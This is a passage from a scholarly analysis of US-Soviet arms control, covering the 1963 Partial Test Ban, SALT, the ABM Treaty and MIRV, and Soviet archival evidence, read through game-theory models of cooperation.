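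This account seems to give domestic politics too small a role to explain the events of 1955. Coe and Vaynman argue that hawks can block treaties mainly because each side refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other's hawks. But inspectors could not have answered Anderson's objection that the Soviet Union would rearm faster. Complaints about monitoring can also be a pretext. Fearon notes that American military officials often raised them about SALT I when they really disliked its terms. If officials dropped their objections when monitoring improved, monitoring was probably the real problem.

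### What each reading predicts

The table below lists the evidence that could distinguish the readings. It applies to one weapon and one period at a time, since a government may want a lead in missiles while fearing a race in defences. Failure to agree does not by itself show deadlock, because governments with any of the other preferences may also fail to agree. They may be holding out for better terms, in which case their private papers should contain a lot of argument about numbers and concessions. Or they may fear inspectors, in which case the papers should show concern about protecting their own secrets.

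| Evidence | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Spiral | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Private documents** | Officials want a limit they can enforce, but would take a lead if the rival stopped | Officials would stop if they were sure the rival had, and build for fear of falling behind | Officials assume the rival knows they are peaceful, and grow surer of its hostility as it arms | Officials prefer the race to an equal limit, even one the rival would keep |
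| **Terms sought** | Limits on weapons both want, with penalties for cheating | Limits on the weapons each fears most, with proof of restraint | Steps that show peaceful aims, if officials see that they have caused fear | Terms the rival will refuse, or limits that cost the government nothing or bind mainly the rival |
| **Role of monitoring** | Deters cheating by exposing it early | Reassures each side that the other has stopped | Helps only if officials believe good news about the rival | Serves as a pretext, so better monitoring brings new objections |
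| **Cheating when unobserved** | Likely whenever it would bring an advantage | Unlikely unless a government expects the other to cheat | Precautions that the rival mistakes for cheating | Likely if a limit restricts something the government wants |
| **Cause of collapse** | Cheating goes unpunished, or the future comes to matter less | One side loses confidence in the other, which may still be complying | Each side takes ambiguous acts as proof of bad faith | A government comes to want the weapon it gave up |

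## What does the Partial Test Ban show?

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded no nuclear weapons from November 1958 until September 1961. Throughout that time, each superpower could choose whether to resume testing while its rival held back, so the episode bears directly on how each ranked T and R. The talks that accompanied the halt led to the 1963 treaty, which *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) calls the first major formal arms control agreement between the two sides in the Cold War.

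### The moratorium

Public fear of fallout led the governments to negotiate. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific, almost twice as powerful as planned, spread radioactive debris over the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and protests against testing grew around the world. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces what followed through declassified American documents. Moscow announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing. That summer, scientists from East and West met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Eisenhower then offered to halt tests for a year if the others did the same. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all hurried through more tests before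 negotiations opened on 31 October.

American officials disagreed about the value of a test ban. A panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe expected the United States to be ahead in nearly every class of weapon by the end of 1958, so a ban would protect its lead. Lewis Strauss, until recently the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the weapons, wanted to keep testing. Eisenhower told him that the commission's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future".

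The halt never became a binding agreement. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he continued the suspension voluntarily. A summit that might have settled the remaining issues collapsed in May 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. In August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Kennedy told his National Security Council that "we should clearly resume testing fairly soon", although he worried about the reaction at the United Nations.

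The Soviet Union tested first, on 1 September, a day after announcing that it would. By the end of the year it had set off 59 explosions, including one of 50 megatons. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed an atmospheric test ban that required no inspectors, but Khrushchev rejected it. After the third Soviet test, Kennedy ordered underground tests, which began on 15 September. American atmospheric tests followed in April 1962.

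### Twenty inspections or three

A country can detect an atmospheric test from abroad by sampling the air for radioactive debris and recording the pressure wave. In September 1961, American acoustic sensors picked up the first Soviet explosion almost as soon as it happened. Underwater tests were also fairly easy to check for, according to *New knowledge structures or just common ground* (Pharo, 2003), and tests in space seemed too complicated and expensive to be very tempting.

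Rock traps the debris from an underground test. The main sign at a distance is a tremor, which can look like a small earthquake, so the United States insisted on sending inspectors to some of the suspicious sites. According to Pharo, the inspectors might have had to search 500 square miles for radioactivity confined to 150 square feet, and drill to find it.

The governments argued for three years about how many visits to allow each year. Burr and Montford's documents and a chronology in Time give these offers:

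| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20 | No new offer |
| November 1961 | No new offer | None |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

In private, Kennedy had authorised his negotiator to accept five.

American officials expected roughly 100 unidentified tremors a year above an agreed size, and the figure of 20 was a fifth of that. If the Soviet Union had hidden ten tests among them, three inspections at randomly chosen sites would have had a 27 percent chance of exposing at least one test, eight a 58 percent chance and twenty a 90 percent chance. These figures assume that inspectors always recognised a test site when they reached it. The real odds were worse because inspectors could easily have missed the spot, though intelligence reports might have helped them choose better than at random.

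American estimates of the number of tremors were also too high. After underground tests in 1958, Air Force analysts concluded that small Soviet earthquakes were much more common than the Geneva scientists had assumed. Soviet delegates rightly disputed this, but the Air Force's work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. By 1962 an American research programme, Project VELA, had shown that fewer tremors could be confused with explosions than previously thought. If the true number was 50 instead of 100, eight visits would have had an 86 percent chance of exposing one of the ten hidden tests, almost as good as twenty visits on the old estimate. Washington lowered the number of visits it demanded, while Moscow argued that the new findings made inspectors unnecessary.

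Pharo thinks the number of inspections mattered less than who controlled them. Moscow wanted to supervise any visits itself, which the Americans thought would defeat their purpose. Khrushchev had some grounds for calling the inspectors spies, because Eisenhower had privately valued inspection as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. In his memoirs Khrushchev wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman's theory fits this dispute well, because Washington needed more access to catch cheating than Moscow could safely give.

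### Kennedy's speech and the Moscow treaty

In the spring of 1963, Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev agreed in secret letters to hold high-level talks in Moscow. Kennedy announced the talks on 10 June in a speech at American University. He called for an easing of the Cold War and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained. Khrushchev praised the speech as the best by any president since Roosevelt and, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, allowed the Soviet press to reprint it.

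Other Soviet responses came quickly. Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production five days after the speech, as Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) recounts, and within ten days the two governments had agreed on the hotline. On 2 July he called for a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, which he had refused when the United States proposed it earlier. The Moscow talks opened on 15 July and produced a text in ten days. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect on 10 October, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

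The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called these months "the Kennedy experiment" and thought they showed that unilateral steps like those Osgood had proposed could work. In passages quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, he argues that Washington ended the experiment because the Soviet Union responded too well. Moscow had begun making its own proposals, and the administration risked losing control of the process just as West Germany was objecting and an election year was approaching. An essay from Harvard's Belfer Center puts the end later, with some steps continuing under President Johnson, and credits the approach with reciprocal cuts in military budgets, troops in Central Europe and the production of nuclear material for weapons.

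Kennedy may not have been running an experiment. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that he did not hear of GRIT until the 1980s and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. At least one conciliatory Soviet act that June was also not a reply to Kennedy. The day after the speech, Moscow stopped objecting to a plan to send United Nations observers to Yemen. It had objected because it wanted the Security Council to authorise the mission, and NZPA-Reuter's *U.N. Observers To Go To Yemen* reported that the Council had just done so.

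### What the treaty stopped

These test counts come from *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They leave out the two bombs dropped on Japan and list joint American–British tests as British.

| Period | American tests | Share underground | Soviet tests | Share underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 1962 | 300 | 30% | 221 | 1% |
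| 1963 | 47 | 91% | 0 | – |
| From 1964 | 683 | 100% | 494 | 100% |

The treaty moved testing underground without slowing it. The United States averaged about 24 tests a year from 1951 to 1958, before the moratorium, and 25 a year from 1964 to 1990. The Soviet average rose from 10 to 18. Both countries went on developing new warheads. They had first set out to negotiate a ban on all tests, but that ban was not ready for signature until 1996 and has never taken effect. The New York Review of Books called the 1963 treaty the outstanding example of disarmament talks as a "theater of delusion".

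That judgement overlooks public health. Burr and Montford cite an American government study completed in 2001 that tentatively linked fallout from 1950s tests to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Underground explosions release very little fallout if the rock contains them, but the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* (2025) notes that many vented radioactive material. France and China refused to sign the treaty and exploded another 69 weapons in the atmosphere by 1980.

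### Why 1963?

Many accounts credit the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 with making the treaty possible. Two months after the crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, but he had already offered three in 1960. Pharo considers the crisis overrated as an explanation. The United States had proposed a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, so American policy had not changed. If Khrushchev had come to dread nuclear weapons, he had more reason to compromise on a comprehensive ban, which would have slowed their development.

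Alarm over fallout explains the form of the treaty better than its date. It gave both governments a reason to stop the tests that people could see and measure, but little reason to stop testing underground. Much of the pressure disappeared once the visible tests ended. *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), by the historian Paul Boyer, describes how Americans' involvement with the issue of nuclear weapons sank to a low level after the Senate vote. Alarm explains the date less well because it had been strong since the mid-1950s, and Moscow had turned down an atmospheric ban when Eisenhower offered one in April 1959.

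China was a newer concern. Kennedy's advisers expected a treaty to put pressure on Beijing, which was close to its first bomb, and he told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Moscow would consider joint action against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev did not respond to the hints, but a treaty that isolated China was useful to him. His quarrel with Mao Zedong was now in the open, and the Soviet and Chinese parties were holding bitter talks in Moscow that same month. The Soviet foreign minister's wife told the American ambassador that the treaty would help to call Beijing to account when it tested. China tested anyway, in October 1964. Still, the rivalry with Beijing helps to explain why Khrushchev changed his mind in 1963, and it had little to do with how he ranked American restraint against American arming.

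### How well the games fit

The end of the moratorium looks like defection in a prisoner's dilemma. Moscow tested while the United States was holding back, and to carry out 59 explosions in four months it must have begun preparing while the talks were still going on. Kennedy retaliated within a fortnight. Yet Moscow announced its decision openly. It may also have expected the Americans to resume soon, and Kennedy's remark in August shows that this expectation would have been right. Moscow was also behind in weapons development. A Soviet diplomat told an American colleague that his country was reacting to Kennedy's military buildup and to a more advanced American weapons programme, which had carried out many more tests. CNA finds that nuclear cooperation lasts longer when neither side thinks it is losing ground to the other, and this halt preserved an American lead. The resumption is therefore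 good evidence that Moscow disliked that halt, but weaker evidence that it would have broken one that left the two sides equal.

The ban on atmospheric tests is closer to a case of solved enforcement. Each side could detect a violation at once and respond in kind, and the table shows no American or Soviet atmospheric test after 1963. Cheating would have gained them little, since they could test most designs underground. If T is only 3.1 instead of 4, the threshold for d in the repeated prisoner's dilemma falls from 0.5 to 0.09, so even a very impatient government would comply. But enforcement was almost as easy in 1959, when Moscow rejected such a ban, so good monitoring made the treaty safe to sign but did not give Khrushchev a reason to want it.

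The reassurances exchanged in June 1963 were friendly but required little sacrifice. Kennedy gave up atmospheric tests in a year when the United States carried out 43 tests underground. A government seeking superiority could have made the same promise, so by Kydd's model Moscow should have learned little about American aims from it. The three leaders had also agreed to the Moscow talks before Kennedy spoke. His speech probably made it easier for Khrushchev to accept a limited treaty three weeks later. The unverified cutbacks that followed are what Osgood would have predicted, but neither government took a step that it could not easily reverse.

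Deadlock best explains why the treaty exempted underground tests, at least for the American military and perhaps for Moscow. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep testing to "achieve or maintain superiority in all areas of nuclear weapons technology", and they accepted the treaty only on conditions that included further testing. Pharo suspects that Moscow agreed once it could test underground on a large scale, because an earlier ban would have let the Americans pull further ahead. He had no Soviet archives to confirm this, but the test counts are consistent with it. The Soviet Union had carried out two underground tests by the end of 1962, against 89 American ones, and carried out 23 in 1964 and 1965.

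Kennedy's civilian advisers fit the deadlock reading less well. A government using monitoring as a pretext would be expected to raise new objections when monitoring improves, but the advisers lowered their demands. However, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Kennedy in 1962 that a ban on all tests would probably favour the United States, because it was already ahead in developing smaller weapons with high yields. Such a ban would have let Washington limit the race while keeping its lead over Moscow. Khrushchev nevertheless offered to accept one with two or three inspections a year, which is hard to explain if the Soviets preferred the race, unless he was counting on an American refusal or planning to cheat.

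## What do SALT and the ABM Treaty show?

The test ban left both governments free to build missiles, and by 1967 each was also working on defences against the other's. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which ran from 1969 to 1979, covered both missiles and defences. They produced a tight limit on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) but, for years, no limit on missiles with several separately aimed warheads (MIRVs). The same officials handled both weapons at the same time, so the general level of trust between the two countries can't explain the difference.

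### From Glassboro to Moscow

In January 1964, American officials first suggested giving up missile defences. The head of the American disarmament agency told Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, over lunch that both countries could do without a large system, which would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion, according to Dobrynin's memoirs, quoted in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021). By the end of 1966 the matter was more urgent. *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1966), McNamara's draft memorandum to President Johnson, reported that Moscow had begun to deploy a defence around the capital and was adding missiles in hardened silos faster than intelligence analysts had forecast.

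Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, and had McNamara argue against missile defences over lunch. McNamara's case was that if the Soviet Union defended its cities, the United States would add enough warheads to get through. The Soviet Union would then have to respond, and both countries would end up with more weapons and be no safer. A caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". McNamara later recalled that Kosygin was angry and replied that defence was moral and attack immoral.

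Kosygin had other reasons to refuse. He had no authority from the Politburo to bargain, and Soviet leaders wanted to reach equality before they negotiated, as Kieninger (2016) points out in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*. The United States had 1,054 intercontinental missile launchers and expected the Soviet Union to have at most about 550 by mid-1968, so a freeze would have preserved an American lead. Soviet officials may also have disagreed about defences. In August, according to a memorandum held by the National Security Archive (1967), Dobrynin hinted to an American official that there had been a long debate in Moscow. Dobrynin thought McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin privately.

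Moscow agreed to talks in June 1968, but its invasion of Czechoslovakia in August delayed them, and the Nixon administration did not open them until November 1969. By then the Soviet position had changed. When the Americans proposed very low limits on defences in April 1970, the Soviet side accepted in principle at once. It offered a separate treaty on defences that summer, and in July 1971 its chief negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, sounded out the Americans about a complete ban.

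American scientists and officials had been putting McNamara's argument to their Soviet counterparts for years, and they may have persuaded them. But Moscow's interests had also changed. In 1967 only the Soviet Union was deploying a defence. By 1970 the United States was building one, called Safeguard, with better electronics, and the Soviet Union had caught up in missiles. Moscow could have made these offers because it was convinced that defences were dangerous or because it expected to lose a race to build them.

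### What the agreements limited

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972. President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. The main limits below come from the treaty text at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* and Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

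| Agreement | What it limited | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defended areas | 2 | 2 |
| | Interceptors | 200 | 200 |
| Protocol, 1974 | Defended areas | 1 | 1 |
| | Interceptors | 100 | 100 |
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Silos for intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| | Launch tubes on submarines | 710 | 950 |
| | Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
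| SALT II, 1979 | Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, later 2,250 | 2,400, later 2,250 |
| | Of these, launchers of missiles with MIRV and bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,320 |

The ABM Treaty allowed each country one defended area around its capital and another around a missile field, at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not grow into a national defence. According to an official summary reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, this meant that each country's retaliatory missiles could still get through the other's defences.

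The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union more land-based and submarine-based missile launchers than the United States, and American critics attacked it for that. But the United States was not building more launchers, while the Soviet Union was producing eight or nine missile submarines a year. At that rate, according to an American briefing paper, *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), the Soviet Union could have had 80 to 85 modern submarines with more than 1,000 missiles within five years. Kissinger later wrote in *Time* that the Pentagon had chosen the American totals long before anyone thought of arms control. The totals also left out bombers and warheads, in which the United States was ahead.

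Both sides monitored the limits mainly with satellites, which the agreements called "national technical means of verification". Article V of the Interim Agreement, reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), provided for each side to use them. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022), the two governments also promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring. This suited both, since restraint benefits a country only if its rival can see it.

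The negotiators could limit less because they relied on satellites, which can't count the warheads inside a missile. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons out would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

### The weapon they left out

Johnson authorised the American MIRV programme in January 1965. Earlier plans had relied on decoys to get missiles past a defence, according to the National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control*, but nobody doubted that a heavy attack with MIRV would overwhelm any defence then possible. The United States first tested MIRV on 16 August 1968, finished testing in the summer of 1970 and began deploying it that year. The Soviet Union began testing its own MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974.

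Time's *Busload of Megatons* reported plans to put MIRV on 500 land-based and 496 submarine missiles. With three warheads on each land-based missile and up to twelve on each submarine missile, they could carry 7,452 warheads. Counting one warhead on each of the other 714 missiles brings the total to 8,166, with no new launchers. Nixon's aide Alexander Haig put the count in June 1972 at about 5,900 American warheads and 3,700 Soviet ones.

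Total stockpiles obscure the effect because they include short-range weapons, many of which the United States was retiring. The American total fell from about 26,000 warheads in 1970 to 24,100 in 1979, by the Department of Energy's count, while Norris and Kristensen estimate that the Soviet total rose from 11,600 to 27,900.

A ban on missiles with multiple warheads would have been easiest before testing finished. Satellites and radar could detect a test in which one missile released several warheads, but nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile in its silo held. Cheating on a test ban would therefore have been detected quickly, as restraint in a repeated prisoner's dilemma requires. Once testing was complete, a violation might have gone undetected indefinitely, giving even a very patient government a reason to cheat.

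Smith proposed in 1969 that both sides "stop where we are", with no new launchers, no MIRV and no missile defences. His agency predicted that the Soviet Union could otherwise put eight warheads on each of 400 heavy missiles by 1978, giving it 3,200 warheads to use against about 1,000 American Minuteman missiles. Smith also thought that suspending MIRV tests was the only thing Moscow might accept in return for halting its missile construction. Nixon did not let him present the plan. In October Nixon told Kissinger that MIRV was the one issue "we really want to hold the line on", and the American delegation had no permission to raise the subject in the first round of talks. Kissinger later complained that Moscow had ignored American hints about a ban, which is hard to reconcile with those instructions.

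Congress wanted a ban. In April 1970 the administration offered one, but on terms that Kissinger expected Moscow to refuse:

| | Testing | Production | Deployment | Inspectors on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **American proposal** | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| **Soviet proposal** | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

Each government's proposal exempted what that government needed most. The American proposal would have let the United States, which had nearly finished its tests, go on making warheads, while the Soviet one would have let the Soviet Union, which had not begun testing, catch up. The Americans also wanted to inspect Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and have Moscow dismantle early warning radars, as the analyst Michael Krepon recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009). An official advisory committee under the banker John McCloy told Nixon that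 American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors. Krepon quotes Kissinger, who wrote in his memoirs that the American offer was attractive because it would give the administration a "positive public posture".

Nixon's officials gave several reasons for wanting MIRV. The Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year, and Congress would not pay to match it. In a 1985 essay quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, called MIRV a cheap answer to that buildup and a hedge against Soviet missile defences. The case for a hedge should have been much weaker after April 1970, when the Soviet Union accepted low limits on those defences, but the programme continued. In July Laird's deputy, David Packard, told Kissinger that MIRV would be easier to defend in Congress if the Soviet Union kept a small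 missile defence around Moscow, of the kind MIRV was supposed to counter.

It is uncertain whether Moscow would have accepted a ban on better terms. The Soviet delegation did not raise MIRV in the first round either. Kissinger's associate William Hyland, whom Krepon also quotes, considered the refusal to ban MIRV the key decision in SALT I. But he doubted that Nixon could have forced the Pentagon to accept both a ban and a sharp limit on defences and then persuaded the Soviets to agree.

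### Kissinger's second thoughts

At a press briefing on 3 December 1974, Kissinger said of the decisions of 1969 and 1970, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". In 1979 he told senators that both countries would have been better off if they could have avoided developing MIRVs. Krepon doubts that Kissinger had failed to think the implications through, since he had written to Nixon in July 1970 about the danger Soviet MIRVs would pose to American missiles.

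His view of an arms race in which both sides had MIRV changed. In June 1972 he told senators that the American lead in warheads would last through the five-year agreement even if the Soviets deployed MIRV. By March 1973 he was telling a colleague that it did no good to have equally many, because "that just makes it a first strike world again". *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, a history published by the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, explains that Soviet missiles could lift much heavier loads, so a couple of hundred of them with accurate MIRV could destroy America's best land-based missiles in a surprise attack. Podvig's research suggests that American officials exaggerated how soon this could happen, but the fear still made an unrestricted race look worse than a ban.

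By then Kissinger had little to trade. In May 1973 he asked Brezhnev to stop testing MIRV on land-based missiles while the United States kept its own. Brezhnev refused, and Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In March 1974 he proposed a higher ceiling on MIRV for the United States and a higher overall total for the Soviet Union, but Brezhnev insisted on equality. That November, Brezhnev and President Ford agreed at Vladivostok on the ceiling of 1,320 that later went into SALT II. It was high enough to let both sides continue most of their programmes. Because warheads inside missiles were hard to count, SALT II counted every missile of a type tested with MIRV as carrying MIRV.

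### Limiting numbers and racing on quality

Historians once described SALT mainly as an attempt to make deterrence more stable. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) observes that recent scholars have argued that Washington pursued a much more competitive policy. In *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), the historian John Maurer argues from newly opened archives that American leaders used the talks to steer the competition into areas where the United States was strong. In a May 1969 memo, Kissinger described the aim as preserving equality at worst and "a U.S. edge at best".

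Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how American officials came to support limits on missile defences for different reasons. Laird and Packard thought American electronics would produce a far better system than anything the Soviet Union could build, and they wanted all twelve planned Safeguard sites. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie. Once Laird and Packard saw that Congress would not pay for more than two sites, they began to favour a treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to two as well. Smith and Secretary of State William Rogers wanted low limits because they thought any defence would upset the balance.

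The following summer, senators seemed willing to pay for more sites to protect missile fields, and Laird and Packard regretted the offer. In 1971 the Pentagon demanded four American sites for each Soviet one. The American delegation spent most of a year on this demand before reducing it to two for one. The Pentagon then proposed thousands of short-range interceptors beside American silos, while the Soviet Union could still defend only Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger rejected this because they knew the Soviets would accept only equality. Laird and Packard settled for the right to keep testing and a clause that let either side withdraw if its supreme interests were at stake. The United States used that clause in 2002.

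The political scientist Brendan Green, in *The Revolution that Failed*, extends the argument to 1979. He argues that American leaders thought new technology might undermine either side's ability to retaliate, so an advantage was worth pursuing. The United States was good at technology but struggled to get Congress to fund large forces, while the Soviet Union could build in quantity, so it made sense for Washington to cap numbers and compete on accuracy, submarine hunting and cruise missiles. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told his British counterpart that one attraction of cruise missiles was that they made verification harder.

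Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) debated Green's book with him in *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11*. Charles Glaser objected that American officials liked weapons that could hit Soviet missiles but seldom asked how many Soviet warheads would survive an attack, which they needed to know if they hoped to escape retaliation. He also thought Green underrated the influence of the Joint Chiefs, whose support a president needed to get a treaty through the Senate. Green replied that officials had little time for such calculations, and that Carter had refused to make concessions to win the Joint Chiefs' support for SALT II. Perkovich's review, *The Revolution That Failed*, argued that Green had attacked a straw man but found his archival material revealing. Glaser's first objection weakens the claim that the policy was well reasoned, but it doesn't show that officials wanted equal limits.

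Green also gives a reason for refusing a MIRV ban other than a wish for superiority. Officials feared that once they suspended tests, Congress would never let them resume, even if the Soviets cheated. Moscow could then drag out the talks while it kept building. Smith himself agreed that a moratorium would be hard to end. This fear of being the only side to show restraint would fit a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, but it applies better to an informal pause than to a treaty with a withdrawal clause.

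The political scientist Steve Weber (2014) argues in *Cooperation and Discord in U.S.-Soviet Arms Control*, first published in 1991, that the two governments learned to cooperate on missile defences but failed to do so on MIRV. He extends Axelrod's approach to real negotiations and treats the two weapons as separate cases. Moscow's change of mind after Glassboro fits his account. Laird and Packard's conduct does not, since they kept looking for an advantage after the Soviets had agreed to equal limits. The documents on MIRV fit Maurer and Green's account better than Weber's, because they show that the White House got the outcome it wanted.

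### Two weapons, two games

The officials' papers suggest how they ranked the outcomes for each weapon:

| Officials | Weapon | Likely order | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and Rogers | ABM | R > T > P > S | Stag hunt |
| Laird and Packard | ABM | T > P > R > S | Deadlock |
| Nixon and Kissinger, to 1972 | MIRV | T > P > R > S | Deadlock |
| Kissinger, from 1973 | MIRV | T > R > P > S | Prisoner's dilemma |

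These preference orders are inferences. The third is the least certain, because Kissinger's confidence before the Senate in 1972 was partly salesmanship. If the third order is right, Kissinger at first ranked mutual arming (P) above mutual restraint (R), and his regret amounts to reversing that ranking.

The officials' attitudes to monitoring support this reading. A complete ban on defences would have been the easiest to verify, because any test would have been a violation. Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating to keep their own right to test, which suggests that cheating was not the Pentagon's main concern. Yet on MIRV, the same department insisted on inspectors whom McCloy's committee considered unnecessary. That demand looks more like the pretext one would expect in a deadlock, although the Joint Chiefs had been asking for inspections since the Johnson administration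 and may have been sincere.

Officials with deadlock preferences accepted the ABM Treaty because Congress would not fund more sites. The Pentagon could not have raced without that money, so the real alternative to a treaty was S, in which the Soviet Union built defences and the United States did not. Even someone who prefers a race to equal limits prefers equal limits to S. Congress had already funded MIRV, so a MIRV race remained possible, and Nixon chose it.

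The treaty was also easy to enforce. Large radars take years to build and satellites can detect them, as they later did the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. Cheating would also have brought little advantage, because a few hundred extra interceptors could not have stopped thousands of warheads. The failure to limit MIRVs made the ABM Treaty safer to sign because it let both sides deploy more warheads.

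Nixon's advisers also understood that a complete ban on defences would lead almost automatically to a ban on MIRV, because it would remove MIRV's main public justification. When Smith revived the idea of a complete ABM ban in January 1971, Kissinger went to Dobrynin within days with a counter-proposal that let Moscow keep its defence in return for three American sites. Smith tried again in July, after Semenov's approach, and Nixon stopped him. Nixon accepted low limits on defences but refused a complete ban, partly because it would have endangered MIRV, in which he expected the United States to stay ahead.

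## What do Soviet archives show about Moscow's aims and fears?

Historians have no Soviet record comparable to the American memos that show in detail what Nixon and Kissinger wanted from SALT. During the Cold War, outsiders inferred Soviet aims from weapons and speeches. *Perceived Images* (Frei, 1986), a study for the United Nations, compared the two governments' official statements but warned that these reflected declared policy and not necessarily conduct. Since 1990 researchers have had interviews, private papers and a few archives, but much of the General Staff's and Politburo's record remains closed.

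### The evidence and its gaps

John Hines, a former US Army officer and defence analyst, began interviewing Soviet generals, missile designers and party officials in 1990. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) reported the results to the Pentagon office that had sponsored the work through a contractor, BDM. Hines's doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), used largely the same interviews.

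Hines asked people from different institutions the same questions and tried to interview them separately. He acknowledged that memories fade and that former officials defend themselves and their old employers. He could seldom check their accounts, because he failed to get useful material on the years after 1960 from the party and defence ministry archives. His witnesses also disagreed about some important facts. Two said that Moscow had deployed "Dead Hand", a system that, once leaders had activated it in a crisis, could automatically order a retaliatory launch if sensors detected nuclear explosions. Two others said that the military had rejected the automatic trigger.

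One of the witnesses, Vitaly Katayev, had worked in the party's defence industry department. He kept copies of official documents, including missile test results and production plans, which are now at the Hoover Institution at Stanford. These documents don't depend on anyone's memory, but they aren't fully independent of the interviews, because Katayev also helped Hines work out who had made which decisions in Moscow. Historians can also draw on East German military files and on *The Big Five*, an insiders' account of Soviet arms control policy by Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolai Detinov.

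### War plans and first use

None of the evidence Hines collected points to a Soviet plan to start a nuclear war. In 1968 the leading Soviet missile research institute told Defence Minister Andrei Grechko that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. In a 1972 exercise, officers told Brezhnev that a simulated American attack had killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 percent of industry, then asked him to press a button to retaliate. General Andrian Danilevich, who was there, recalled that Brezhnev's hand trembled and that he repeatedly asked Grechko whether this was only an exercise. The General Staff never circulated the results, and its later models assumed less damage.

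A government that does not want war may still plan to fire first if it thinks war is about to begin. In the 1960s, Soviet crews needed five to six hours to fuel a missile and another two or three to attach the warhead. Commanders expected to lose their missiles if they waited, so they planned to strike if they saw the Americans preparing to attack. By the mid-1970s a launch took about a minute, and planners preferred to fire after detecting an American launch but before the warheads landed. The political leaders renounced pre-emption around 1980, though Hines concludes that the military never entirely gave it up.

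This is close to Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and faster missiles eased that fear by making it safer to wait. The fear had some basis, since American war plans also included a pre-emptive option (Burr and Savranskaya 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*).

After German unification, the German defence ministry concluded from East German files on Warsaw Pact exercises that the Soviet Union had planned to use nuclear weapons first. But Hines cites the historian Beatrice Heuser, who found that in these exercises NATO was always the first to prepare a nuclear strike. Soviet generals did plan to fight on Western territory. By the early 1980s they had a strategy for reaching the Rhine with conventional forces alone, relying on new SS-20 missiles to deter NATO from a nuclear reply. General Gelii Batenin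 implied that the SS-20 had increased some officers' appetite for war. Western analysts could not have told from the tanks and missiles whether Moscow meant to carry out this plan or only to have it ready.

### Could Soviet missiles have disarmed the United States?

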